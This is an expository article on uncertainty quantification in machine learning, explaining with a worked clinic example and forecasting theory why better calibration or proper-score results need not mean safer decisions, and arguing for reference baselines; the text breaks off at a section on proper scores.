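# Why good scores for uncertainty estimates do not guarantee safe decisions, and the case for simple reference baselines

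## Uncertainty estimates, the scores used to judge them, and reference baselines

In statistics and machine learning, uncertainty quantification means estimating how likely a model's output is to be wrong, or how far off it may be. A classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into categories, can return a probability with its label. A model that forecasts temperature can return a range around its best guess, and a chatbot can attach a confidence score to an answer. Doctors, engineers and automatic controllers use these estimates to decide when to rely on an output.

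Researchers usually judge uncertainty estimates by a single number, averaged over a test set of cases with known answers. The most familiar scores are calibration error and log-likelihood. A growing number of researchers argue that these scores can improve without any improvement in the decisions people base on the model. In *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of most commonly used scores and propose replacing them with scores based on the losses that result from decisions. A compatible remedy is to compare every uncertainty method with a reference baseline, a simple forecast, policy or method whose behaviour the evaluator knows in advance.

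### From a probability to a decision

Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, describe a program that reads eye scans for signs of disease. It gives one patient a 0.1% chance of disease and another a 30% chance. Both are below 50%, so a program that output only the more likely label would call both patients healthy. A doctor who saw the percentages would probably handle the two cases differently.

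Where the doctor should draw the line depends on what the two possible errors cost. Suppose that a missed case costs M, that a needless treatment costs F, and that correct decisions cost nothing. For a patient with probability p of disease, leaving the patient alone has an expected cost of p × M, and treating has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. Treatment is the cheaper choice when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, that is, when p > F / (F + M).

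If both errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. If missing a case is nine times as harmful as treating someone needlessly, the threshold drops to 10%. For the rule to give the right decision, the estimated probability only has to fall on the correct side of the threshold.

Machines can apply the same rule without a doctor. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) describes a system in which a learned model predicts the risk of a collision, and a risk above a threshold triggers a rejection. The paper also gives the usual reason for caring about calibration, which is that a risk score helps with a safety decision only if its numerical value is meaningful. A 10% threshold is useless if a score of 10% could correspond to any actual level of risk.

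A model can also abstain or defer to a person when it is not confident enough, which is called selective prediction. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning* (Dietterich, 2024) gives the aim as high accuracy on the remaining predictions. The confidence threshold again depends on the penalties involved. Schneider and colleagues show that if a model predicts a number and is penalized by the square of its error, and the penalty for abstaining is λ, it should answer whenever its predicted variance is at most λ. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have more varied alternatives to answering. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) lists asking the user to clarify the question, revising an answer that the supplied documents may not support, and going back over the reasoning.

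### Randomness and ignorance

A predicted risk of 15% may be based on thousands of similar patients in the training data, 15% of whom fell ill. If the training data include no similar patients, the same figure is little better than a guess.

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome, and it remains even when the process that generates the outcome is fully known. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, gives the example of measuring a table with a ruler. Each measurement differs a little from the last, and further measurements are just as noisy. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more data or a better model could reduce it. Valdenegro-Toro's example is a classifier trained on a hundred pictures of dogs and one of a cat. It does badly on cats, and more pictures of cats would help.

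A common formula splits the total for an input x and outcome y:

H[y | x] = E[H[y | x, θ]] + I[y; θ | x].

H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is, and θ stands for the model's parameters, which are uncertain. The first term on the right is the average entropy once the parameters are fixed, and it measures aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the mutual information between outcome and parameters (how much learning the right parameters would tell us about the outcome), and it measures epistemic uncertainty. A deep ensemble, which is a set of separately trained neural networks, illustrates the difference. If two networks both give a 50% chance of disease, their average is 50%, which has an entropy of one bit, all of it aleatoric. If one network gives 0% and the other gives 100%, the average and its entropy are the same, but the uncertainty is all epistemic.

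The split between chance and ignorance is less clear-cut than the formula makes it look. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call it a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either one depending on the model and its inputs. Liang and colleagues repeat a standard example in which two classes overlap on one measurement but may separate cleanly once someone adds a second, so what looked like irreducible chance was ignorance. The distinction is still useful to a decision-maker, because ignorance is a reason to order another test or call in a specialist, whereas with pure chance there may be nothing left to do except act on the probabilities.

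### The scores

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of the cases given 70%, about 70% happen. It is a property of a whole set of predictions, since a single patient either has the disease or does not. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives its ideal form as the average of |Pr(Y = 1 | c) − c| over the confidences c that a model states. In practice the evaluator sorts n predictions into bins of similar confidence and computes

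ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / n) × |oₖ − cₖ|,

where nₖ is the number of predictions in bin k, oₖ the observed frequency in it and cₖ the average stated probability. Some authors also report the maximum calibration error, which is simply the largest gap in any bin. Valdenegro-Toro recommends it for risk-averse uses, where a weighted average might hide one bad bin.

Log loss and the Brier score judge each prediction against its own outcome. With outcomes yᵢ coded as 1 or 0 and stated probabilities pᵢ,

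log loss = −(1/n) Σᵢ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)],

Brier score = (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

Lower is better for both. Log loss, also called negative log-likelihood, is especially high for confident mistakes. When an event happens, the log loss is 4.6 if the forecast gave it a probability of 1%, compared with 0.7 if the forecast gave it 50%.

Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. For the Brier score, if the true probability is q and the forecaster reports p, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term does not depend on p, and the second is zero only when p = q. This is the main advantage of proper scores, and ECE lacks it. A classifier that is right 80% of the time and assigns 80% confidence to every input has an ECE of zero, although its confidence does not help distinguish right answers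 from wrong ones. Valdenegro-Toro lists this among the ways to "cheat" calibration.

AUROC measures how well a model tells them apart. It is the chance that a randomly chosen error gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct answer:

AUROC = Pr(u_error > u_correct) + ½ Pr(u_error = u_correct),

where u is the uncertainty score. A value of 0.5 is what random scores would achieve, and 1 is perfect separation. Only the order of the scores counts, so an evaluator could halve every stated uncertainty and leave AUROC unchanged. For selective prediction, researchers often draw a risk–coverage curve as well. Coverage is the share of cases that the model answers, and risk is the error rate among those. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) treats AUROC and this curve as the usual tests of whether a score helps with decisions such as abstaining, and calibration as a separate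 matter.

Research on language models mostly uses ranking measures. Liang and colleagues found 146 papers that test whether an uncertainty score predicts correct answers, and 81 of them report only ranking measures. Readers cannot tell from those 81 papers whether a threshold of 10% corresponds to an actual probability of 10%.

### Two models of the same patients

An invented example shows how a model with better scores can lead to worse decisions. A clinic sees two equally large groups of patients, whose true risks of disease are 15% and 1%. Model A estimates these risks as 9% and 1%, and Model B estimates them as 15% and 8%. A missed case does nine times as much harm as a needless treatment, so the clinic should treat anyone whose risk is above 10%.

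Model A is off by six percentage points for half the patients and correct for the rest, so its ECE is 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.030. Model B is off by seven points for the other half, so its ECE is 0.035. These calculations put each stated probability in its own bin and assume enough patients for frequencies to match the true risks. The Brier score for A is 0.15 × 0.85 + 0.06² = 0.1311 in the first group and 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 in the second, or 0.0705 on average. The table gives the remaining scores. Its last two columns are for comparison, with one forecast that states the overall disease rate of 8% for everyone and another that states the true risks.

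| | Model A | Model B | 8% for everyone | True risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated risk, first group | 9% | 15% | 8% | 15% |
| Stated risk, second group | 1% | 8% | 8% | 1% |
| ECE | 0.030 | 0.035 | 0 | 0 |
| Log loss | 0.249 | 0.265 | 0.279 | 0.239 |
| Brier score | 0.0705 | 0.0712 | 0.0736 | 0.0687 |
| AUROC | 0.738 | 0.738 | 0.500 | 0.738 |
| Patients treated | nobody | first group | nobody | first group |
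| Cost per patient | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.47 |

Model A has a better ECE, log loss and Brier score. It also has a smaller maximum calibration error, 0.06 against 0.07. The two models have the same AUROC if each predicts the more likely label, because both then label every patient healthy, are wrong about the same patients (those who turn out to be ill), and assign higher uncertainty to the first group.

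But Model A's estimate of 9% is just below the threshold, so a clinic that follows it treats nobody. The average loss per patient is half of 0.15 × 9 plus half of 0.01 × 9, or 0.72. A clinic that follows Model B treats the first group, so its average loss is half of 0.85 × 1 plus half of 0.01 × 9, or 0.47, the same as if it knew the true risks. Model B's error is larger than Model A's, but it changes no decision because the true risk of 1% and the estimate of 8% are both below the threshold.

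Selective prediction gives a similar result. If the clinic sends the half of its patients with the most uncertain predictions to a specialist, it refers the same half with either model, and the error rate falls from 8% for all patients to 1% for those not referred. If the clinic instead refers anyone whose stated risk is above 10%, it refers the first group when using Model B and nobody when using Model A.

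A defender of the scores could fairly reply that the example depends on the threshold. If a missed case cost 19, the threshold would be 5%. The clinic would then treat everyone if it used Model B, at a cost of 0.92 per patient, but only the first group if it used Model A, at a cost of 0.52. A does better at any threshold between 1% and 8%, B does better between 9% and 15%, and elsewhere they tie. Log loss and the Brier score correctly rank A higher on average across many possible thresholds, each using its own weights. But the clinic has only one threshold, and B does better there.

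Under a proper score, the true risks get the best expected score, as they do in the table, but this does not determine which of two imperfect models will lead to better decisions. An evaluator with real patients also cannot tell how close a model has come to the best score. As Schneider and colleagues point out, that would require the true distribution, which nobody has.

### What "safe" means

"Safe" here means that acting on the estimate leads only to bounded harm, including in rare cases and on unfamiliar inputs. A lower average cost does not guarantee this. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) uses a similar definition, taken from engineering, in which safety is the reduction of both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harmful outcomes. Risk is the expected cost, calculated from a known distribution, and epistemic uncertainty is what remains when the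 distribution is unknown or only partly known. Outcomes count as harms only if their cost is severe enough, which excludes a bad film recommendation.

Varshney and Alemzadeh give several reasons why a good average score does not guarantee safe decisions. The training data may come from a different population than the cases the model is later used on. Even when the population is the right one, some regions may have so little training data that the model's behaviour there depends almost entirely on its built-in assumptions. Averages also describe the long run, while a deployed system may make only a few predictions, each of which matters to someone.

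Rare errors have little effect on an average score, however serious they are. Suppose that one input in a thousand is of an unfamiliar kind, and that the model is always wrong on these inputs with 99% confidence. These errors can add at most about 0.001 to the ECE. They add less than 0.005 to the log loss, even though log loss penalizes confident errors more than the other scores do. Increases this small are easy to miss, even if each error sends home a patient with a fatal disease.

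That calculation assumes that the test set includes unfamiliar cases, but it often doesn't. Rudner and Toner give the example of a self-driving car trained on the roads of San Francisco and then sent to Boston in winter, where it encounters snow. They write that a model calibrated on familiar data is not guaranteed to stay calibrated on meaningfully different data.

Abstaining when confidence is low is the natural safeguard, but it depends on the same uncertainty estimates. Classifiers usually assign low confidence to inputs near the boundary between two categories, which makes sense if there are plenty of examples there, because the categories overlap. Varshney and Alemzadeh warn that distance from the boundary means very little in regions without examples, so a strange input may lie far from the boundary and receive high confidence. They would send rare combinations of features to a person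 regardless of the score. Human review takes time, so a system that acts within milliseconds can only stop in some orderly way.

The same objection applies to the cost figures in the patient example, since 0.47 is also an average. Measuring decisions accounts for the consequences that the usual scores leave out, but it does not by itself cover rare or unfamiliar cases.

### References with known behaviour

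A score can improve without decisions becoming safer. The patient example shows that this is possible, but how often it happens is an empirical question. An evaluator should therefore compare each method with a baseline whose behaviour is known beforehand. For example, an ECE of 0.030 is easier to interpret next to the table's third column, where a forecast that cannot distinguish one patient from another has an ECE of zero.

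That column is an example of a no-information reference, a baseline that ignores the individual case, such as always stating the base rate or always taking the same action. Comparing an estimate with this baseline shows whether the estimate helps at all. In the clinic, treating everybody gives a loss of 0.92 per patient and treating nobody gives 0.72. Model A also gives 0.72, so the clinic gains nothing by using it at this threshold, whereas Model B lowers the loss by 0.25 per patient. For selective prediction, Valdenegro-Toro describes an equivalent test that compares a model against random uncertainty scores. Discarding predictions at random leaves the accuracy of the rest unchanged, so a useful score must improve it. The patient example shows that a model with good scores can fail to beat even a no-information reference.

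A constructed baseline is a simple method whose uncertainty estimates have a stated property that follows from how the method is built, as long as its assumptions hold. It lets us check whether an elaborate method delivers at least what a simple one provides by design. Conformal prediction, for instance, produces ranges that contain the truth at a chosen rate, such as 95 times in 100, provided that new data resemble the old. A Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions, gives an exact variance for each prediction under its own assumptions. *Trustworthy Prediction with Gaussian Process Knowledge Scores* (Butler, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses this variance to derive a score between 0 and 1 for how far the observed data have reduced the uncertainty of a prediction. This score is directly relevant to unfamiliar inputs, about which a test-set average gives little information.

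A known-truth reference can show whether an estimate is correct. It is the exact probability or posterior distribution (what the data leave plausible), which is known because the experimenter designed the process that generates the data. The last column of the table is an example. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, build such references by taking real input data and generating artificial outcomes from a process they chose. They do so because most benchmarks test epistemic uncertainty through a substitute task, such as spotting inputs unlike the training data. They argue that success at the task does not show that the estimate is correct, and that even a perfect estimate may not solve the task. However, these references are less realistic, so an estimate that is correct for an invented process may be wrong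 for a real hospital.

A badly chosen reference can mislead as much as a badly chosen score. A confidence curve plots how the average error falls as an evaluator removes the most uncertain predictions. One popular reference for these curves is an "oracle" that removes predictions in order of their actual errors. But a standard deviation describes only the typical size of an error, so even flawless standard deviations would fall short of the oracle. *Confidence curves for UQ validation* (2022) therefore advises against using the oracle to judge standard deviations, and recommends the curve that would result if each error were a random draw with the stated standard deviation.

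## What theory shows about calibration scores

Suppose half of a clinic's patients have a 90% risk of disease and the other half have a 10% risk. A constant forecast of 50% is perfectly calibrated, like the earlier forecast of 8% for everyone, and so is a forecast that states each patient's true risk. But the log loss is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) for the constant forecast and 0.325 for the true risks.

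The first forecaster needs to know only the overall rate of disease to be calibrated. Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019) prove a general version of this in *Evaluating model calibration in classification*. For any function h of the input, a forecast is calibrated if it gives each case the frequency of the outcome among cases with the same value of h. The forecast is the base rate if h is constant, and the true probability if h has a different value for every input. Infinitely many calibrated forecasts lie in between, including some that group patients by something as irrelevant as their birthday.

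A miscalibrated forecast can also be more useful than a calibrated one. In *Calibration*, a review of the theory, Foster and Vohra (2011) imagine a place where dry and rainy days alternate. A forecast of 50% every day is calibrated. A forecast of 10% before each dry day and 90% before each rainy day has an ECE of 0.1, because it never rains after the 10% forecasts and always rains after the 90% ones. But someone who takes an umbrella only when the forecast is above 50% will be right every day with the second forecast. With the first, they will never take an umbrella and will be wrong half the time.

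### Grouping loss

The constant forecast fails because it gives unlike cases the same probability. The error that results is called grouping loss, an idea that *Calibrating sufficiently* (2021) traces to Kull and Flach. Let S be the stated probability, Y the outcome (1 or 0), Q the true probability for the individual case, and C the frequency of the outcome among all cases with the same S. The expected Brier score then splits into three parts:

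E[(S − Y)²] = E[(S − C)²] + E[(C − Q)²] + E[Q(1 − Q)].

The first term is the calibration loss and the second is the grouping loss. The third comes from chance, and no forecast can remove it. For the clinic's constant forecast, the sum is 0.25 = 0 + 0.16 + 0.09. Log loss splits the same way, into 0.693 = 0 + 0.368 + 0.325. Recalibration, which means adjusting the stated probabilities until they match observed frequencies, can reduce only the first term.

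Grouping loss is hard to measure because nobody knows Q for a real patient. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) estimate part of it in *Beyond calibration*. They sort the test cases into bins by stated confidence. They then fit a decision tree on half of the data to divide each bin into regions of similar inputs, and use the other half to measure how often the model is right in each region. If a 70% bin contains one region where the model is right 60% of the time and another where it is right 80% of the time, the bin mixes cases with different chances of being right. The variance of these frequencies, corrected for chance variation and the width of the bins, is a lower bound on the grouping loss. It misses differences within a region, so a high estimate is a reason to reject a model, but a low one doesn't show that the grouping loss is small.

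The team estimated grouping loss, the part of the error that calibration misses, in 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of familiar objects, most of the classifiers had substantial grouping loss, and recalibration did not remove it. On ordinary ImageNet photographs they had little or none. A language model that assigned questions to topics had no detectable grouping loss on the five topics it was trained on, but a clear amount on five new ones. Grouping loss was therefore largest on unfamiliar inputs, where a safe decision depends most on the estimate.

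Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, asked Mistral-7B, a small language model from 2023, for the birth dates of 5,000 people. They scored its confidence by checking whether repeated answers agreed. Across all the people, the scores were close to the actual share of correct answers. They were also satisfactory for Americans and French people, but badly off for almost all Indian and Chinese people. Yet the estimated grouping loss was only 0.0021, smaller than the calibration loss of 0.0134. Grouping loss is an average (and here a lower bound), so it can also be small while the confidence scores for some groups are useless.

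*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) describes a different approach. It uses a more powerful reference model as a stand-in for the true probabilities, so the estimate is only as good as that model.

### Calibrated forecasts of any sequence

The constant forecast is calibrated only if the base rate does not change. In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster can remain calibrated while conditions change without knowing anything about what is changing.

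*Asymptotic Calibration*, by Foster and Vohra, treats forecasting as a game against nature. Each day the forecaster announces a probability of rain, and nature chooses the weather. If the forecaster's rule involves no randomness, nature can keep the forecasts miscalibrated by making it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeping it dry otherwise. The forecaster must therefore be allowed to randomise. Nature may know the method and the whole history, but cannot foresee today's random draw. A forecasting method then exists that becomes calibrated on every possible sequence of weather, with a probability as close to 1 as one likes.

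Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, gives a short proof. Each day for T days, a forecaster announces one of N evenly spaced probabilities of rain. Suppose for now that the forecaster knew nature's strategy, including any randomness in it. The forecaster could then work out each day's chance of rain and announce the nearest permitted value. Rounding adds at most 1/(2N) to the expected calibration error, and random variation adds at most ½√(N/T), so the total is at most 1/N if T is at least N³.

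The forecaster does not know nature's strategy, so the proof uses von Neumann's minimax theorem. In a finite game with randomised strategies, if a player can secure some result by replying to each of the opponent's strategies, then that player has a single strategy that secures it against all of them. So one forecasting strategy keeps the error below 1/N whatever the weather. Getting the error down to 10% takes at most 1,000 days. According to Hart, several journals rejected the result without review because it "cannot be true", and it was published seven years after the technical report.

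The forecaster in this theorem uses past outcomes but no meteorology. An examiner might try to catch this forecaster by checking calibration separately on chosen days. For instance, if the weather repeats two dry days and two rainy ones, a constant 50% forecast is calibrated on odd days and on even days, but not on days that follow two dry ones, when it always rains. Foster and Vohra report that such checks help only up to a point. Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra proved that a forecaster can pass any countable list of them at once, including every check that a computer program could carry out.

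Most machine-learning models are evaluated on a fixed test set and get no feedback between cases, so this game does not describe them. For these models, the constant forecast is enough to show that good calibration is not evidence of insight. The theorem shows that the same is true of systems that readjust their probabilities as outcomes come in, even if they have a long record of calibration through changing conditions. Such readjustment can still be worthwhile. Hart notes that a forecaster can take anyone else's forecasts and produce calibrated ones whose Brier score is better by the original calibration error, so calibration need not make forecasts less informative.

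### Tests that an ignorant forecaster can pass

An ignorant forecaster can also pass many tests other than calibration. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, considered every test that takes a record of forecasts and outcomes and returns a pass or a fail. His theorem applies if the test ends after a finite number of periods and if someone who states the true probabilities passes with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever the truth is. For any such test, there is a randomised way of forecasting that requires no knowledge of the process and passes with probability at least 1 − ε on every sequence of outcomes.

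The reasoning is again minimax. If the data come from a process picked at random from several, the mixture is itself a process, and a forecaster who knew it could pass the test by stating its probabilities. Since the forecaster has a good reply to every such mixture, one strategy works against all the processes. Keeping the test secret doesn't help much, because a random choice among fair tests is also a fair test, and the forecaster can prepare for it.

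Olszewski and Sandroni considered tests that must still fail a bad forecaster in finite time but may wait forever before passing a good one, and Foster and Vohra summarise the results. If the examiner can also demand the forecaster's complete theory, including what the forecasts would have been had events gone differently, there is a test that an ignorant forecaster cannot beat, though it may take an extremely long time to fail anyone. If the examiner sees only the forecasts actually made and the outcomes, the impossibility result holds again. Shmaya extended it to all Borel tests of forecasts against outcomes, which include any test that an evaluator is likely to write down.

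These theorems establish that passing a fair test of this kind does not prove knowledge, but they have less force in practice than they seem to. Someone evaluating a neural network usually has the network itself, not just a record of past forecasts, and can run it on inputs that never came up. Passing without knowledge may also require too much computation. In *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, Fortnow and Vohra (2009) constructed a quick test that an ignorant forecaster can pass only by solving hard computational problems. Their later review explains that the test reads the outcomes as a number followed by its factors, so a forecaster who could pass without knowledge could also factor large numbers. Ordinary training procedures also aren't designed to produce forecasts that pass a test without knowledge.

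Replacing calibration with log loss does not by itself solve this problem. Foster and Vohra's review considers a test that a forecaster passes if its log loss matches the lowest achievable value. But the examiner cannot know that value for real patients. The review concludes that proper scores are suitable for comparing two forecasters but not for checking one forecaster against an unknown truth.

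### Comparing two forecasters

An examiner can judge forecasters much more easily when there are two and one knows the truth. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) showed that a simple test can then identify the informed one. According to Foster and Vohra, the test needs no prior knowledge of the process, uses only the forecasts actually made, and reaches any desired precision within a fixed time.

The difference in log loss between two forecasters corresponds to a likelihood ratio, which is the product of the probabilities one forecaster gave to what happened, divided by the same product for the other. If 18 of 20 patients in the clinic turn out the way their true risks made more likely, the ratio is nearly 1,600 to 1 in favour of the forecaster who knew those risks over the one who said 50% for everyone. On average, each patient adds 0.368 to the logarithm of the ratio, which is exactly the difference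 between the two log losses.

A forecaster is unlikely to score far better than an expert who states the true probabilities. Suppose each forecaster's score is the product of the probabilities they gave to the outcomes that occurred. The expected value of the rival's score divided by the expert's is at most 1, so after any given number of cases, the chance that this ratio is 100 or more is at most 1%. A rival might keep the ratio near 1 by making almost the same forecasts as the expert, but those forecasts would be nearly right. *On comparison of expert* (2017) shows that a set of requirements for comparing two forecasters leaves essentially one possible test, which also depends on this ratio.

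Feinberg and Stewart (2008) proposed a different comparison, called cross-calibration, which tests each forecaster's calibration separately for every combination of forecasts. Among the clinic's patients to whom the expert gives 90% and the other forecaster gives 50%, nine in ten fall ill, so the other forecaster fails. Someone who states the true probabilities passes with probability 1, whatever the others do. An ignorant forecaster can pass alongside such an expert only for a set of processes that is small in a topological sense.

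These theorems require one forecaster to know the truth, a demanding condition that weakens their case for reference baselines. Neither a base-rate forecast nor the neural network under test meets it. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) showed that if no forecaster is informed, each can independently produce false forecasts that pass a test designed to find an informed one, however the data turn out.

Beating the base rate can still support a weaker conclusion. The 1% bound also holds with the roles reversed, so if outcomes really followed the base rate, a method would beat it by a factor of 100 at most one time in a hundred. A method that beats it by that much almost certainly has information the baseline lacks, although it may still be far from the truth. Foster and Vohra accept the same lower standard when they discuss how to judge fund managers, requiring an informed expert only to outperform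 some alternative. The theorems apply in full to a known-truth reference, because the experimenter who designed the process is the informed forecaster.

### Bins and sample size

So far the frequencies have been exact, as if the clinic had endless patients. With real data, an evaluator has to estimate the ECE from bins, and the estimate can be too high or too low.

Wide bins can hide calibration errors. Suppose a model assigns 72% to events whose true probability is 78%, and 78% to events whose true probability is 72%. If both kinds are equally common and fall into one bin, the errors cancel and the bin adds nothing to the ECE. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, warn that this makes it hard to tell whether a lower ECE reflects better calibration or more cancellation. With unlimited data, binning can underestimate the calibration error but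 never overestimate it.

Small samples have the opposite effect. Even if a model is perfectly calibrated, the observed frequency in a bin differs a little from the stated probability by chance, and these differences don't cancel out because the ECE counts each one as positive. In a bin with m cases and a true probability p, the average gap is roughly 0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/m). Using more bins increases this gap because each bin has fewer cases.

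This bias can give a less informative forecast a better score. Suppose 200 patients have true risks spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and ECE is estimated with 15 bins of equal width. A forecaster who states each patient's true risk has about 13 patients in each bin and an expected ECE of about 0.085. A forecaster who says 50% for everyone uses a single bin and has an expected ECE of about 0.028. The true ECE is zero for both. With 10,000 patients, the expected values fall to about 0.012 and 0.004, but the constant forecast still appears about three times as well calibrated.

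Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured the bias by simulating models with known calibration error and confidence scores resembling those of real image classifiers. The usual estimate (ECE), with 15 bins of equal width, was most biased for perfectly calibrated models. Bins with equal numbers of cases did better, and the best number of bins grew with the sample size. The choice of estimate also affected which of three recalibration methods would be selected for ten real networks. The usual ECE selected the same method as their best reconstruction of the true error for three of the networks, and an estimate that chose the number of bins adaptively did so for seven.

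*Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (Gruber and Buettner, 2022) shows that the upward bias in estimates of calibration error shrinks as the test set grows, and that it depends more on test set size when the true error is low. Recalibration lowers the true error, so the estimates before and after it are biased by different amounts, and the apparent improvement depends on the number of test cases. *Bandwidth Selection in Kernel Density Estimation for Model Calibration* (2026) covers kernel methods, which replace bins with a weighted average over nearby forecasts but still require the evaluator to choose how close a forecast must be to count as nearby.

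When there are more than two categories, the usual ECE also evaluates only the category with the highest predicted probability. Vaicenavicius and colleagues give the example of two classifiers in a self-driving car. Both assign a 90% probability to the road being clear, but one assigns the remaining 10% to a person and the other to an animal. The usual ECE treats these outputs as identical, even though the car might need to respond differently. Nixon and colleagues found that scoring each category separately can change how effective a method appears. On ImageNet, a simple recalibration method cut the usual ECE by 78%, from 0.067 to 0.015, but cut the category-by-category error by only 19%, from 0.224 to 0.181.

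### What a calibrated forecast guarantees

The best argument for measuring calibration is that a person who acts on a perfectly calibrated forecast is guaranteed to do at least as well, on average, as if they always took the same action. Among the cases given a probability of p, the outcome happens in a fraction p of them, so the action that is best for a risk of p is the best single action for that group. This is true for every value of p, so no fixed action can do better overall.

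Miscalibrated forecasts lack this protection. In the earlier clinic, whose two groups had risks of 15% and 1%, a model that swapped the two figures would treat the wrong group. The average loss would be 1.17 per patient, compared with 0.72 for treating nobody.

Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, prove something stronger for choices between two actions. Of all decision rules that use only the model's stated probability, the best is to recalibrate it and then apply the threshold from the costs. They also split the regret, meaning the extra cost compared with knowing the true risks, into a part due to miscalibration and a part due to grouping. For cases with stated probability p, observed frequency c(p) and decision threshold t, the first part is

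(F + M) × |c(p) − t|

if the model's decision differs from the one that c(p) calls for, and zero if it does not. F and M are again the costs of a needless treatment and a missed case, 1 and 9 in the clinic. Model A put the 15% group at 9%, just below the threshold of 10%. Its regret for those patients is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, or 0.25 averaged over everyone, which accounts for all of its extra cost. Recalibration would remove it.

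The forecast of 8% for everyone leads to the same decisions as Model A, but recalibration cannot improve it because it is already calibrated. All of its regret comes from grouping. Perez-Lebel and colleagues derive bounds on this part of the regret from the grouping loss, which here is 0.07² = 0.0049. The bounds are 0.033 and 0.264, and the actual regret of 0.25 is close to the upper one. Grouping loss causes the most regret when the calibrated probability is near the threshold, because people with the same forecast are then most likely to need different decisions.

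The researchers tested these formulas on six language models and 14 sets of hate-speech data, with 11 decision thresholds. Their estimate of the miscalibration regret accounted for 88% of the variation in how much a standard recalibration method improved decisions, whereas ECE and similar measures correlated very poorly with the improvement. Their combined estimate accounted for 83% of the variation in the gain from fine-tuning (training part of the model further on the new task), compared with at most 20% for the calibration errors, Brier score and AUROC. Part of this advantage comes from the design of the formulas, which, unlike the general scores, include the threshold and the costs. This supports using the formulas when the costs are known.

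The guarantee is weaker than it may appear because it compares a forecast only with fixed actions. A constant forecast always recommends the same action, so it meets the guarantee without doing any better than a fixed action. The guarantee also covers only averages over the population used to check calibration, so it does not rule out harm to a particular group within that population.

### Calibration for groups and for decisions

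Multicalibration requires the forecast to be at least approximately calibrated within every group on a chosen list, and the groups may overlap. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) explains the need with an example. A language model could be underconfident about the capitals of US states and overconfident about citations for theorems in functional analysis, and still be perfectly calibrated overall. If the list includes both kinds of question, multicalibration rules this out. The guarantee about fixed actions then holds within each group, so for groups that do not overlap, acting on the forecast does at least as well as any policy that assigns one action to each group.

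*On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting* (2026) shows that if a group violates multicalibration, a small correction to the model can reduce its log loss or squared error, which are both proper scores. Perez-Lebel and colleagues use the regions from their grouping-loss estimate as the groups, and prove that correcting the forecast within them improves decisions on average. In their experiments, the correction took far less computing time than fine-tuning but produced smaller gains. Multicalibration gives no guarantee for groups missing from the list, and groups with few members provide too little data to check.

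Decision calibration, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2021, requires a model's forecasts to correctly predict the average loss from acting on them, for every decision problem in a chosen class. With two actions, this means that the average predicted risk must match the observed frequency of the outcome among the cases that receive each action. The user then knows the average loss in advance and cannot reduce it by switching everyone who receives one action to the other. These guarantees do not cover decisions outside the class.

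U-calibration is for forecasters who do not know what decisions people will make. The U-calibration error is the most by which the loss from following the forecast exceeds the loss from the best fixed action, across all decision problems with bounded stakes. If it is zero, no user would have done better with a fixed action. Hu and Wu's calibration error for decision making is stricter. It is the most that a user could reduce their loss by recalibrating the forecast before acting on it, again across all bounded problems, so a low value means that no user loses much through miscalibration.

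The table applies these ideas to the clinic's own decision and brings back Model B, which stated risks of 15% and 8%.

| Cost per patient | Model A | Model B | 8% for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost predicted from the model's own forecasts | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Actual cost | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Actual cost minus that of the best fixed action | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Saving from recalibration | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
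| Further saving from knowing the true risks | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Model A meets the U-calibration standard here because it does no worse than treating nobody, but it fails Hu and Wu's standard because recalibration would make it much better. Model B makes the best possible decisions but fails decision calibration because it predicts a loss of 0.79 when the actual loss is 0.47.

Taking the worst case can also mislead someone with one particular decision to make. Across two-action problems where F + M = 1, recalibration could save at most 0.030 for Model A, at a threshold just above 9%, and at most 0.035 for Model B, at a threshold just below 8%. Model A is better by this measure, although Model B suits this clinic better.

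The forecast of 8% for everyone meets all three standards for this decision and every other, but it costs the clinic 0.25 more per patient than a forecast that separates the two groups.

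## What theory shows about log-likelihood and other proper scores

Because log loss and the Brier score penalize grouping loss as well as miscalibration, much of the case against calibration error does not apply to them. This does not establish that they rank imperfect models by usefulness.

### The case for proper scores

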